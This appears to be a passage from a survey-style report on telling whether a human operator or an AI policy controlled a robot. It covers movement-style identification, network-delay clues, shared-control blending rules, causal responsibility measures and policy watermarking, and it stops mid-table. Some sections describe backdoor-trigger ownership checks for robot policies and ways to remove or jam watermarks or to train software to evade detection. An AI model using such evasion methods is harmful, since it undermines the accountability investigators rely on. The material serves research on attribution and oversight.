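Other studies have compared people with actual driving software. In *Are you a robot?* (2024), licensed drivers used a steering wheel in a simulator that also ran an automated driving agent. Nearby cars pooled camera images and other data to classify each vehicle as human-driven or automated. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025) uses roadside video from a junction in Austin, Texas. A language model compares five-second tracks of automated and human-driven cars to find differences in speed, smoothness, following distance, lane keeping and response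 to signals.

Such a classifier learns how particular people differ from particular software. It may stop working when a company updates its software, and a developer could use the classifier in training to make the software harder to detect. A Waymo car that follows a remote agent's suggested path should still look automated, because its own software does the steering. A person driving a Tesla remotely works from delayed video and may not drive like the people in the training data. These are inferences from how the systems work, and they apply equally to robot arms.

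### Delay as a clue

A remote operator's commands have to cross a network. Bonaci and colleagues report that in field experiments with surgical robots, performance depended on the length of the delay, variation in the delay and lost data. All three can leave traces that software could measure. The idea of using these traces to detect a human operator, described below, is inferred from how remote links work.

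The most useful clue would be a response too fast to have come from a remote operator. Suppose a home robot had the same delays as Motional's cars, 300 milliseconds to the operator and 80 back, and its operator needed 200 milliseconds to react to something they saw. The operator's response to an unexpected event would take at least 580 milliseconds to appear in the robot's movements. If the robot caught a falling cup after 200 milliseconds, something nearer the robot must have started the catch. That could be an AI policy or a simple reflex in the safety software, and a person might still have been directing everything else.

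A slow response reveals much less, because a policy on a distant server faces the same network delays as a person, and a local policy may be slow or deliberately delayed. An owner could add 200 milliseconds of delay at the home router and see whether the robot's reactions slowed by the same amount. If they did, the decisions were probably coming over the network, but the test would not show whether a person or a program was making them.

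An investigator who also has a recording of the operator's hands can do much better. *Motion Comparator* (2024) describes a tool that plots an operator's movements alongside the robot's. In one example, the robot followed a VR controller with a small, steady lag, except when it reached a position where it could not copy the operator. Such a close match over a long and varied task would be strong evidence that the operator's hand was guiding the robot, if the investigator could trust both recordings and their clocks.

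### When a policy learns someone's habits

Recognising an operator's style does not prove that the operator was in control, because an AI may have learned the same style. Many AI systems that control robots learn from demonstrations by human operators. The data for *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), for example, pair what the robot observed at each moment with the action the operator commanded. In the simplest kind of training, the AI learns to respond to each observation with an action as close as possible to the operator's. This rewards it for copying the operator's habits as well as their skill.

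Those habits are visible in demonstrations. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) reports that when people used two robot arms to split an egg, each person tended to bring the arms together in a different area. A policy trained on only one person's demonstrations would probably learn to use that person's area. Fernando Flores, who operates a coffee-pouring robot for work, could therefore leave his style in a policy that pours without him. Software that compared the robot's movements with those of a list of employees might then identify Flores as the operator when he wasn't controlling it. An intruder with enough recordings of an operator could deliberately train such an imitation, and its movements would vary slightly each time, unlike those in a replayed recording.

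This is an inference from how training works. It is more plausible because people in the Disney experiment could barely tell a model from the operator it imitated. To test it properly, researchers would need to train separate policies on different operators, then check whether identification software matched each policy to its operator.

Policies trained on demonstrations from many people might not move like any of them. *The Missing Touch* (2026) notes that differences in operators' skill can make a policy learn less well, which gives developers a reason to select demonstrations or make them more uniform. Wang averaged the movements of pairs of people and trained software to treat each blend as a separate individual. The software rarely mistook a blend for either person, but software trained only on the real people would have had to assign each blend to one of them or reject it.

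Smoothing and assistance can also hide a person's style. If software chooses the final grip, as Honda's AI may have done, that part of the movement is little help in identifying the operator. But in Yan and colleagues' ring task, the software could still usually tell people apart even though the controller guided their hands towards the next peg. Qi found that accuracy varied between 89 and 99 percent across several control settings, but only two people took part, so the experiment gives little idea of how much smoothing would hide an operator's style.

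An operator's style can also change with the surroundings. In *TRIP-Bag*, the same person brought the arms together in different places when the height and position of the equipment changed. A mismatch may therefore mean that the same operator has moved to another desk.

### The cost to workers

A system that recognises operators can also reveal other things about them. Ibragimov and colleagues describe studies that inferred people's age, gender, health, stress and interests from headset movements. Often the researchers could keep the same data and learning method and change only what the software predicted. A company that collects movement data to keep out intruders could therefore use it to profile its staff.

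A robot's movements may reveal its operator's emotions. In *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm*, Qi, Deng and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a robot arm after listening to audio meant to make them joyful, sad, annoyed, pleased or neutral. Software identified the emotional state from the arm's movements with 83.3 percent accuracy, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. Emotions that researchers produce with audio in a laboratory may be easier to distinguish than a worker's mood during an ordinary shift. Qi and colleagues suggest using the method for safety, for example to steady a stressed surgeon's movements, but an employer could also use it to look for annoyed workers.

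A company may hide its operators' names from the households they work in, but someone who recorded the robot's movements might still recognise the same operator on a later visit or in another home. Operators can't change how they move as easily as they can change a leaked password.

One protection is to remove the operator's personal style of movement before the commands reach the robot. Qi (2024) trained an AI to replace an operator's path with a standard one, and the output came close to the standard path. Qi concluded that software could no longer recognise operators from the arm's movements, but gave no accuracy figure. If the method works, investigators also could not use the robot's joint movements to identify the operator. A company could instead check the movements on the operator's own computer, send only the result and delete the raw data soon afterwards. That would expose less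 about the operator, but outsiders would have to trust the company's word that the movements had matched.

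## How is an action divided when human and machine commands are mixed?

Recognising an operator's style does not establish how much of a movement the operator caused. An investigator with a perfect recording of the kitchen arm that knocked over the glass, including every command from the operator and the policy and the rule that combined them, might still not know who or what knocked it over. The rule may give each side a weight, but that weight can be very different from the side's effect on the outcome.

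### Ways to combine commands

Systems that share control go back to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built programs for space operations that inferred a user's task from their inputs. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 on such systems. In 12 papers the person and the machine took turns, in 32 the system blended their commands, and in 22 it inferred what the person was trying to do.

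Taking turns is the easiest arrangement to analyse, because only one side has control at any moment. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems where the person decides when to take over from those where the robot requests help. The distinction matters after an accident, because an operator who was waiting for a request that never came is in a different position from one who was watching the arm and chose not to step in.

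In blending, both sides act at once:

u = αh + (1 − α)r

Here h is the human's command, r is the policy's command, and u is the resulting command. The human's weight, α, ranges from 0, where the policy has full control, to 1, where the person is teleoperating the robot. A takeover is a jump from one to the other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed this idea, called policy blending, as a common description of methods that had looked unrelated. For example, a program that nudges the operator away from obstacles is a policy with a fixed weight.

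In Dragan and Srinivasa's notation, α is the weight given to the robot's command. Other papers, such as *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), use α for the weight given to the human's command. A log entry of "α = 0.8" can therefore mean that either the human or the robot had most of the control, depending on the notation used.

The weight may be constant, or software may recalculate it many times a second. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the operator's weight rises when the policy is uncertain, when the two commands conflict or when the operator's input is large. The system calculates the weight separately for different groups of controls and smooths the changes to give the operator time to react. In *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019), a neural network produces the weight. An investigator would then have to explain that network's output, as well as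 the policy's, to establish why an operator had only 30 percent of the control at a given moment.

Some systems combine human and machine commands without a weight that could be recorded. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts blending with policy shaping, in which the human's command is one of the policy's inputs and only the policy's output reaches the robot. An investigator who looked only at that output would conclude that the policy alone had controlled the robot, even if the person's input had determined the output. In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the operator's command pushes the robot off its course and the policy then brings it back, so the two are combined only in the robot's resulting path.

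A person can also share control at the level of goals. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes an intelligent wheelchair that combines the user's input with its own to choose a nearby place to head for, instead of blending motor commands. The user can then influence where the wheelchair goes without steering it.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that blending a safe command from the operator with a safe command from the machine can produce an unsafe path. For example, the kitchen arm could hit the glass if the operator steered to the left of it and the policy steered to the right. The fault may then lie in the rule that combined the commands, and so with whoever chose that rule.

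### Guessing what the operator wants

A policy that helps an operator to reach for something needs to know what the operator is reaching for. The simplest method is to pick the object nearest to the operator's current position. Dragan and Srinivasa also tested a method that takes account of the path so far. In simplified form, the probability that the operator wants object G is

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp[C(S→G) − C(S→U) − C(U→G)]

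where S is the starting point and U is the current position. C(S→U) is the cost of the path already taken, for example its length, and the other two costs are those of the best paths to the object from the start and from the current position. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to the cup, the cup becomes less likely.

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects by moving their bodies in front of a camera. The software gave either timid help, which never took full control, or aggressive help, which took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the software wrong about the intended object in half the tasks.

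The average task took about 28 seconds, and a wrong guess added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help was slower overall, but Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that it would be more efficient if the software guessed wrong less than 16 percent of the time. In a later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

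Some users in the aggressive mode followed the robot's motion without realising they were not in control, and thought its movement matched their own very well. A video of their arms moving in step with the robot's would appear to confirm that they were in control.

### Three rules compared in SAPS

*SAPS* compares three ways of combining a gamepad user's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Under the takeover rule, the human has full control of the arm's movement whenever they give an input. Under the equal blend, they have half. The third rule sets the human's weight according to the angle θ between the two commands:

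α = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The person's command gets 99.75 percent of the weight when it points in exactly the opposite direction to the policy's, 50 percent when the two are at right angles, and 0.25 percent when they point in the same direction. Under all three rules, the policy gets full control as soon as the person stops giving input.

Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup with a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. They made three attempts at each task with each method and did not know which rule was active. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 participants in user studies, so this group was fairly large for the field.

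| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Time with human input on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Weight based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

On the real arm, every mixture did much better than the person or the policy alone. In simulation, the equal blend was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task required a long movement directly against the policy, and the equally weighted commands largely cancelled out. The policy alone rarely succeeded at any of these tasks. In another simulation, the policy alone completed 91 percent of the subtasks it attempted. An expert using the agreement-based rule raised that to 95 percent while giving input on only 14 percent of steps.

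The last column of the table shows how much of the time participants gave input, not their share of control. They gave input about 45 percent of the time under both takeover and the equal blend, but their input had full weight under takeover and half weight in the blend. Their average weight over the whole task was therefore about 44 percent under takeover and 23 percent in the blend.

The agreement-based weight is even less suitable as a measure of the human's share. If the operator and the policy both pushed the arm straight at the glass, the log would show a weight of 0.25 percent for the operator, even though the operator was commanding that movement. The rule was designed to let people correct the policy, so their weight is high when they disagree with it and almost zero when they agree.

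The weight α also does not cover the robot's hand, which has a separate rule. Once the operator opens or closes the hand, the policy cannot reverse this on the real arm for five seconds. If the arm dropped a glass, an investigator would need the record of who last opened the hand rather than α.

### Counting subtasks

Another approach is to divide the job into subtasks and count how many the person controls. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, did this for two robot arms that drilled holes, placed brackets and fastened screws on a laboratory model of a building's façade. Their Subtask Allocation Ratio (SAR) is the human's average weight in each subtask, averaged over all the subtasks:

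SAR = (1/N) × (ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_N)

N is the number of subtasks, and ᾱ₁ is the human's average weight during the first subtask. Every subtask counts equally, so two seconds spent choosing a target count as much as twenty seconds spent drilling. Chen and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments, in which each subtask scores 1 if the person mainly controls it and 0 if the robot does.

In the main experiment, drilling has five subtasks: selecting the target, approaching it, aligning the drill, drilling and retracting. The person did the selecting, approaching and retracting, so the ratio of human subtasks to all subtasks was 0.6. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues divide shared drilling into three subtasks. The person brings the drill near the target, and the robot aligns it and drills, so the ratio is 0.33. The person's role is much the same in both, but the second list omits selecting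 the target and retracting.

The same ratio can also describe different divisions of labour, as Chen and colleagues warn. Their results include two ways of drilling with a ratio of 0.6:

| What the person did | Success | Average tilt of successful holes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the target, approached, retracted | 82% | 2.2° |
| Selected the target, approached, aligned the drill | 72% | 12.2° |

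The first arrangement also gave operators more freedom to recover from mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. But if a hole is crooked, investigators can't tell from a ratio of 0.6 whether the operator or the machine aligned the drill.

A person's effect on the outcome can also change while the ratio stays the same. In good conditions, the automatic system succeeded in 96 percent of attempts and the shared system in 82 percent, so involving one of the ten novice operators made failure more likely. With three-quarters of the relevant view hidden, the automatic system succeeded in 33 percent of attempts and the shared system in 73 percent. The person controlled the same three subtasks in both conditions.

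Chen and colleagues also let some commands bypass the blend. An emergency stop cancels every movement. The operator can also squeeze a grip button to replace the blended command with their own, but a safety filter can still reduce or reject that command. An investigator who calculated the blended command u from the recorded weights could therefore get a command that the motors never received.

### Control by request

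In a conversation, the operator may ask for an action without deciding its content. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two small mobile robots demonstrated at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. A remote operator spoke to a visitor through one robot, while the other was autonomous. The operator could press one of three buttons to tell the autonomous robot to ask the visitor for more details, suggest something different or support the operator.

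When the operator pressed a button, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a remark based on the conversation so far. The robot then waited for a suitable moment, moved towards the visitor and spoke. In one example, the visitor said that dogs were a lot of work, and the operator pressed the button for support. The robot agreed with the operator that dogs were cute and added that walking them was good exercise, an argument the operator had not chosen.

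Lala and colleagues call this "shared agency". If the robot insulted the visitor, the operator would have caused it to speak and the language model would have produced the insult. A blending weight could not represent this division because the two contributions differ in kind. The same is true when a remote agent advises a robotaxi and the car's software plans the movement.

Visitors would have had trouble working out this arrangement. Some turned and talked to the autonomous robot, which stayed silent because the operator had not pressed a button. They could have taken the silence for rudeness or a fault. Lala and colleagues did not formally evaluate the demonstration, so there is no measure of how visitors understood it.

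### Why weight is not causal share

A command's weight in the mix can differ from its role in causing the outcome, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a positive command moves the kitchen arm towards the glass, a negative command moves it away, and the glass falls if the combined command u is greater than 0.1. The human and the policy have equal weight, so α = 0.5. The table shows what happens when their commands are in opposite directions and when they are in the same direction.

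| | Opposing commands: h = +1.0, r = −0.6 | Matching commands: h = +0.3, r = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | u = +0.20, glass falls | u = +0.30, glass falls |
| Human's command replaced with zero | u = −0.30, glass stands | u = +0.15, glass falls |
| Policy's command replaced with zero | u = +0.50, glass falls | u = +0.15, glass falls |

When the commands oppose each other, the glass falls because the operator pushes the arm towards it. The policy pulls the arm away, and without it the arm would move towards the glass faster. Dividing the blame by weight would assign half of it to the policy, even though its command reduced the danger.

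When the operator's and the policy's commands match, either one alone would have made the glass fall. Under a "but for" test, which counts a command as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, neither command would count, even though nothing else moved the arm.

These answers depend on using zero as the replacement. In the opposing case, a pull of −0.8 from the policy would have reduced u to 0.1 and saved the glass. If the policy's job was to keep the arm away from obstacles, we can reasonably compare its actual command with that stronger pull, and by that comparison its weak response made a difference. In the matching case, replacing either command with a slight pull of −0.2 gives u = 0.05, so either side could have saved the glass by backing away.

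Setting one side's command to zero can also change how the two sides are weighted. Under the rules in *SAPS*, an operator who lets go of the controls hands full control to the policy. In the matching case, u would then stay at 0.3 instead of falling to 0.15. An investigator has to apply the robot's actual rule to the replacement command, including any change in the weights.

The answer also depends on whether either side could have stopped the robot. If the operator had an emergency stop and the policy had a safety check that could halt the arm, either one could have saved the glass in both cases. Failing to stop the arm was then a but-for cause, even where the movement commands were not. But it is only fair to count that failure if there was time to stop. Chen and colleagues measured a delay of about 120 milliseconds in their emergency stop, so an operator who noticed the danger 100 milliseconds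 before contact could not have stopped the arm in time.

### Measuring responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles cases like the matching commands. An analyst writes down the relevant variables and the equations that connect them, which here are the formula for u and the rule that the glass falls when u is above 0.1. A command is a cause if changing it, alone or together with other variables, would have prevented the fall. The definition allows those other changes only if the original command would still have led to the fall with them in place.

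Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

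Suppose each command can only keep its actual value or be set to zero. When the commands oppose each other, the operator has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the policy has 0. When they match, the fall depends on the operator's push only if the policy's push is set to zero, and vice versa, so each has a degree of 1/2. This improves on the but-for test, under which neither push was a cause. The degrees are not shares of responsibility, though, since they add up to 6 in the 6–5 election.

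If the policy could also have sent −0.8, its degree of responsibility when the commands oppose each other rises from 0 to 1, the same as the operator's, even though one side pushed towards the glass and the other pulled away. Chockler and Halpern allow the analyst to rule out unreasonable alternatives, but someone still has to decide whether it was reasonable to expect the policy to send −0.8.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two closely related models can lead to different verdicts. He regards this as a strength because it focuses debate on which model best describes the world. That is reasonable for a court that can hear both sides, but less helpful to a company that wants its software to assign responsibility automatically, since whoever chooses the model can largely choose the answer.

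There is some evidence that the measure resembles ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's approach was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what someone believed before acting. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each was. Suppose the operator who pushed at +1.0 was 90 percent sure that the policy would pull back at −1.0, which would have kept the glass safe. They thought there was a 10 percent chance of the −0.6 that it actually sent. The operator's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, although their degree of responsibility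 is 1.

If the operator should have known how weak the policy's pull would be, the calculation can use the beliefs the operator ought to have had, which would give a higher figure. The calculation is harder to apply to the policy, which may have no beliefs in the relevant sense, so an analyst might instead consider what its developers knew. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definitions leave out intentions, which matter for moral responsibility.

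Douer and Meyer instead use information theory in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). Their model traces how information flows between the person, the machine and their surroundings, using entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is, and mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One simple way to apply the idea is to measure how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the policy's commands are known, and credit that remainder to the human.

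Suppose that, over many attempts, the policy always sends −0.6, while the operator sends +1.0 half the time and zero otherwise. The policy's command doesn't help predict whether the glass falls, so the method assigns all the credit or blame to the human. Now suppose the operator always sends +1.0, while the policy sends −0.6 half the time and −1.0 otherwise. The policy's command predicts the outcome perfectly, so the human's share is zero. An accident with h = +1.0 and r = −0.6 could come from either series of attempts. The method therefore describes how a system usually works, but can't determine who caused a single accident.

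The calculation also works poorly when the two commands always match. If the operator and the policy always either both push at +0.3 or both send zero, the policy's command predicts every fall, which leaves the operator with no share. But the operator's command predicts every fall equally well, so reversing the roles would leave the policy with no share.

A multi-agent decision process can describe how control develops over time by modeling a task as a series of steps. At each step, the agents (here the operator and the policy) each see part of the situation and choose an action, and their actions together determine what happens next. An analyst can change one action and run the model forward to see how the other agent would have reacted.

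The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the result. The analyst adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average difference it makes when it joins. If absent agents send zero, the operator gets all the credit for the opposing commands, because the operator's push makes the glass fall whether the operator joins first or second. With matching commands, whichever agent joins first makes the glass fall, so each gets half. The shares add up to 1, which is convenient for dividing a bill, but they still depend on the choice to treat an absent agent's command as zero.

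Running the model forward, instead of reusing the policy's recorded command, can reverse a verdict. Suppose the policy's pull of −0.6 was a reaction to the operator's push, always 60 percent as strong, and an analyst wants to know whether a gentler push of +0.6 would have saved the glass. With the recorded −0.6, u is zero and the glass stands. But the policy would have pulled at only −0.36 against the gentler push, so u would have been 0.12 and the glass would have fallen.

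### When people react to the assistance

An analyst may be able to rerun the policy to see how it would have reacted, but can't do the same with the operator. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, when the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly tried to regain control by moving against it. A strong command in the log may therefore be a response to bad assistance.

This could change the verdict on the opposing commands. Suppose the policy was pulling the arm toward a cup on the far side of the table because it had wrongly inferred that the operator wanted it. The operator pushed at +1.0 to counter the pull, but would have pushed at only +0.1 if the arm had moved freely. Replacing the policy's command with zero and leaving the operator's at +1.0 gives u = 0.5, and the policy appears to have been protecting the glass. But if the operator's push also drops to +0.1, u is 0.05 and the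 glass stays standing, so the policy's pull was a but-for cause of an accident in the direction opposite to the pull.

Assistance can also make people less careful. Dragan and Srinivasa found that users moved less precisely in the aggressive mode, which made it harder for the software to guess what they wanted. A vague command may show that the operator was careless or had learned to leave the details to the robot.

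This feedback makes the formal measures hard to apply. Halpern's account leaves out models in which two variables affect each other. An analyst can avoid such a loop by treating the command at each moment as a separate variable, so that the operator's push affects the policy's next command, which affects the operator's next push. But the real arm in *SAPS* updated its commands 15 times a second, so a ten-second reach would involve 150 commands from each side, and changing one might make no difference.

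Logs can at least show when the operator and the policy were in conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa compared the direction in which the policy would have moved the robot with the direction in which it actually moved, and suggested that this could help detect aggressive but mistaken assistance early. An investigator could use the same comparison to find when an operator was resisting the policy, but it would not show what the operator would have done without assistance. The operator could repeat the reach in a simulator with the assistance switched off, but they would already know about the glass.

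## Can a watermark show which AI policy moved the robot?

To replay the kitchen arm's accident, an investigator needs the policy's commands, which the company may have lost or may refuse to hand over. A watermark could supply some of the missing evidence. It is a hidden statistical signal that a developer adds to a policy's actions and that someone with a secret key can detect later, sometimes from video alone. Researchers detected watermarks reliably in tests where one policy had full control. They did not test the two main methods on robots that a person and a policy controlled together, where a watermark can weaken or mislead investigators.

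Developers want watermarks mainly to catch people who steal their policies. Behzadan (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy for a simulated pole-balancing task to respond in a recognisable way to a secret sequence of situations. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies that act on camera images and written instructions. An owner who suspects that a robot is running a stolen copy can present the secret trigger and see how the robot responds. This test would show which policy is on the robot when it is tested, but not what moved the robot earlier. Showing that would require a watermark in the robot's ordinary movements.

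Some watermarks in a robot's movements can help detect replayed camera video but don't identify who controls the robot. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) add private noise to a simulated arm's commands, then check whether the camera images show the arm responding to it. If they don't, an attacker may be feeding the controller old video. The same check could work whether a person or a policy chose the commands.

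### A wobble that a camera can detect

Many policies are partly random. Given the same camera image twice, the kitchen arm's policy might command 10 centimetres per second once and 10.3 the next time. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, replaced this random variation with noise generated from a secret key, a method they call Colored Noise Coherency. The marked action at step k is

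aₖ = μ(oₖ) + Σ(oₖ) · Wₖ

where oₖ is what the robot observes, μ(oₖ) is the policy's average action in that situation, Σ(oₖ) sets the size of the random variation and Wₖ is the keyed noise. An unmarked policy uses fresh random noise instead of Wₖ.

The key is a starting number for a random-number generator and a frequency band. The software generates ordinary noise from the starting number, filters out most of the noise outside the band and rescales the rest to its original variance. With a band of 0.5 to 5 hertz, the arm's random variation becomes a faint wobble that repeats between once every two seconds and five times a second. The filtered noise follows the same bell curve, so at any single step the marked policy is exactly as likely to choose each action as before. However, each step's noise now depends partly on the noise before it, and an observer with enough recordings could notice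 this.

To look for the mark, the key holder films the robot and estimates its velocity, or that of its joints, from the video. The detector regenerates the keyed noise. The exact number of decisions the policy made per second is unknown, so the detector tries a range of rates and stretches or compresses the noise to fit each one. For each rate, it measures how well the noise matches the movement at every frequency in the band, averages the results over the band and over the robot's joints or directions of motion, and keeps the best score. If the recording began long after the policy started, the detector first estimates the time offset between the two.

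The measure of matching is called coherency:

C(f) = S_WG(f) / √(S_WW(f) · S_GG(f))

S_WG(f) measures how the keyed noise W and the observed movement G vary together at frequency f, and S_WW(f) and S_GG(f) measure the power of W and G at that frequency. The size of C runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Dividing by the power removes the effect of the robot's build, as long as its physics are roughly linear and don't change over time. If nothing else disturbed the movement, a heavy arm that halves every wobble at 2 hertz would have the same size of C as a light one.

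In practice, the policy's own movements and errors in the video do disturb it. The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) is the power of the watermark in the observed movement divided by the power of everything else at that frequency. Under the same assumptions about the physics,

|C|² = SINR / (SINR + 1)

If the watermark is as strong as everything else combined, SINR is 1, |C|² is 0.5 and |C| is about 0.71. If it is a tenth as strong, |C|² is 0.09 and |C| is about 0.30. Coherency falls fairly slowly as the watermark weakens, but chance also produces some coherency in a short recording. When a detector averages ten independent segments, two unrelated signals have an average |C|² of about 0.1, so detecting a weak watermark takes a long recording.

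### How well did the camera method work?

Amir and colleagues tested the method on a real RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot, as it drove to random points on a floor. They made 40 recordings of 50 seconds each, in which the policy made about 1,000 decisions, and tracked the robot with motion capture, which uses several cameras to measure positions precisely. The method was among the best at detection of the four they compared. A rival method based on several sine waves also detected its own mark well, but it often detected the mark even with the wrong key, so it can't reliably tell one owner's policy from another's.

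Detection from ordinary camera video was also nearly perfect, but only in simulation. The researchers ran a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and a running robot 100 times each, using fixed simulated cameras with a clear view from the side or above. In most of the tasks, detection stopped improving after about 1,000 time steps. In further checks with onboard sensor data, it tolerated the random loss of 200 measurements, a fifth of the total in two of the tasks. When the researchers mathematically tilted the motion-capture data from the real robot, detection got worse only beyond about 60 degrees on both axes. They did not test a robot partly hidden by people or furniture, as it often would be in video from a kitchen camera.

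Amir and colleagues present most of these results as curves showing the tradeoff between missed marks and false alarms. The curves show that marked and unmarked runs are easy to separate, but an investigator also needs a fixed threshold and an estimate of how often an unmarked robot would exceed it.

*Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, a follow-up by Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026), uses several keyed noise patterns to send short messages, such as the robot's destination or an operator's ID. Four real RoboMasters each signalled one of four destinations. The decoder identified all four correctly in 19 of 20 runs after six seconds, and in all 20 after ten. With the wrong keys, it was right 24.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. These times are much shorter than 50 seconds, partly because the task was easier. The decoder was given the start time of each message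 and only had to choose the best match from a short list, whereas an investigator must first establish that there is a watermark at all.

Most of the robots in the follow-up ran simple scripted controllers, to which the researchers added the keyed noise. Amir and colleagues had left such non-random controllers for future work. Adding the noise this way makes the method more widely usable, but it also means that a mark doesn't have to come from a learned policy, or from whatever decided where the robot should go. In a simulated football game, the added randomness cut the scoring rate from 1.00 to about 0.9, whether or not the noise carried a message.

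### Can someone remove the wobble?

Amir and colleagues concluded that attempts to hide the mark either failed or damaged the robot's performance. The follow-up is less reassuring, because its results show that how much an attacker must harm performance to hide the mark depends heavily on the task. In a simple simulated navigation task, random noise five times as strong as the watermark cut the decoder's accuracy from 100 to 16.5 percent, close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The robot's average distance from its goal grew by only 0.5 percent, because the random pushes cancelled out over time. In a simulated moon landing, noise slightly weaker than the watermark left every message readable but cut the rate of successful landings from 79.2 to 6.8 percent.

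An attacker who has worked out the secret band can target the watermark more precisely with a filter. In the navigation task, a mild filter reduced accuracy to 22.5 percent and increased the distance from the goal by 4.3 percent. Filtered noise is also partly predictable from its recent past, so Chang and colleagues accept in their follow-up that a trained jammer might cancel some of it, though nobody has yet tried this. They therefore withdrew part of the earlier argument by Amir and colleagues, who had called it impossible to cancel the watermark without the key because nobody could predict the noise.

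### A mark in the random seed

The other main design hides the mark before the policy generates an action. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, work with policies that start from a list of random numbers, called a seed, and transform it into a short run of actions, called a chunk. Some of these policies go straight from images and instructions to actions. Others, called world-action models, first predict how the scene will change and then work out the actions that would change it that way. In either case the seed influences the details of the movement. The owner replaces the ordinary seed z with

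z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

where r is a reference list that only the key holder can generate and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mark.

Each number in z and r is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the two parts of the new seed z′ have variances of 1 − β² and β², which add up to 1. Since a sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, the new seed has exactly the same distribution as the old one. With β = 0.6, z′ is 0.8z + 0.6r, and the variances are 0.64 and 0.36. The key holder can find the correlation of 0.6 between z′ and r, but z′ looks like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key.

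In their main tests, Liu and colleagues set β to 1, so the reference completely replaced the ordinary seed. They used the key to choose which chunks to mark, with at most five in each episode (one attempt at a task). A public episode number made the reference different in each episode. They describe the test reference as having four tones between 1 and 2 hertz. Numbers built from a few tones are not independent, so the seeds in these tests may have been easier to distinguish from ordinary noise than the mathematics above implies.

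### Working back from the actions

The verifier never sees the seed, only the commands that the robot executed. It starts from a random guess, runs the owner's policy on the same camera images and instructions, and compares the resulting commands with the recorded ones. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch, over and over, looking for the seed z that minimises

‖g(P(F(z; o))) − y‖² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) · ‖z‖²

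F is the owner's policy, o is what the robot observed and y is the recorded commands. P keeps only the outputs that the robot executes, and g is any later change to them, such as smoothing. The first term penalises a poor match with the recording, and σ sets how strictly. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises seeds that would be unlikely as random draws. It matters because a single-arm robot may execute only 7 of a policy's 32 outputs, which leaves many seeds that fit the recording about equally well.

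The verifier multiplies the recovered seed by the owner's reference, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means the two are aligned. The verifier repeats this with 32 decoy keys to find out what total a wrong key would give in the same episode, and adjusts the owner's score accordingly. It then adds up the adjusted scores over many episodes.

Liu and colleagues tested two policies, LingBot-VA and π0.5, on simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots. The second column of the table gives the chance that a marked episode scores higher than an unmarked one (guessing would give 0.5). The third shows how often the verifier picked the right key out of 33.

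| Policy and robot | Marked scores higher, 1 episode | Right key, 1 episode | Marks detected, 16 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
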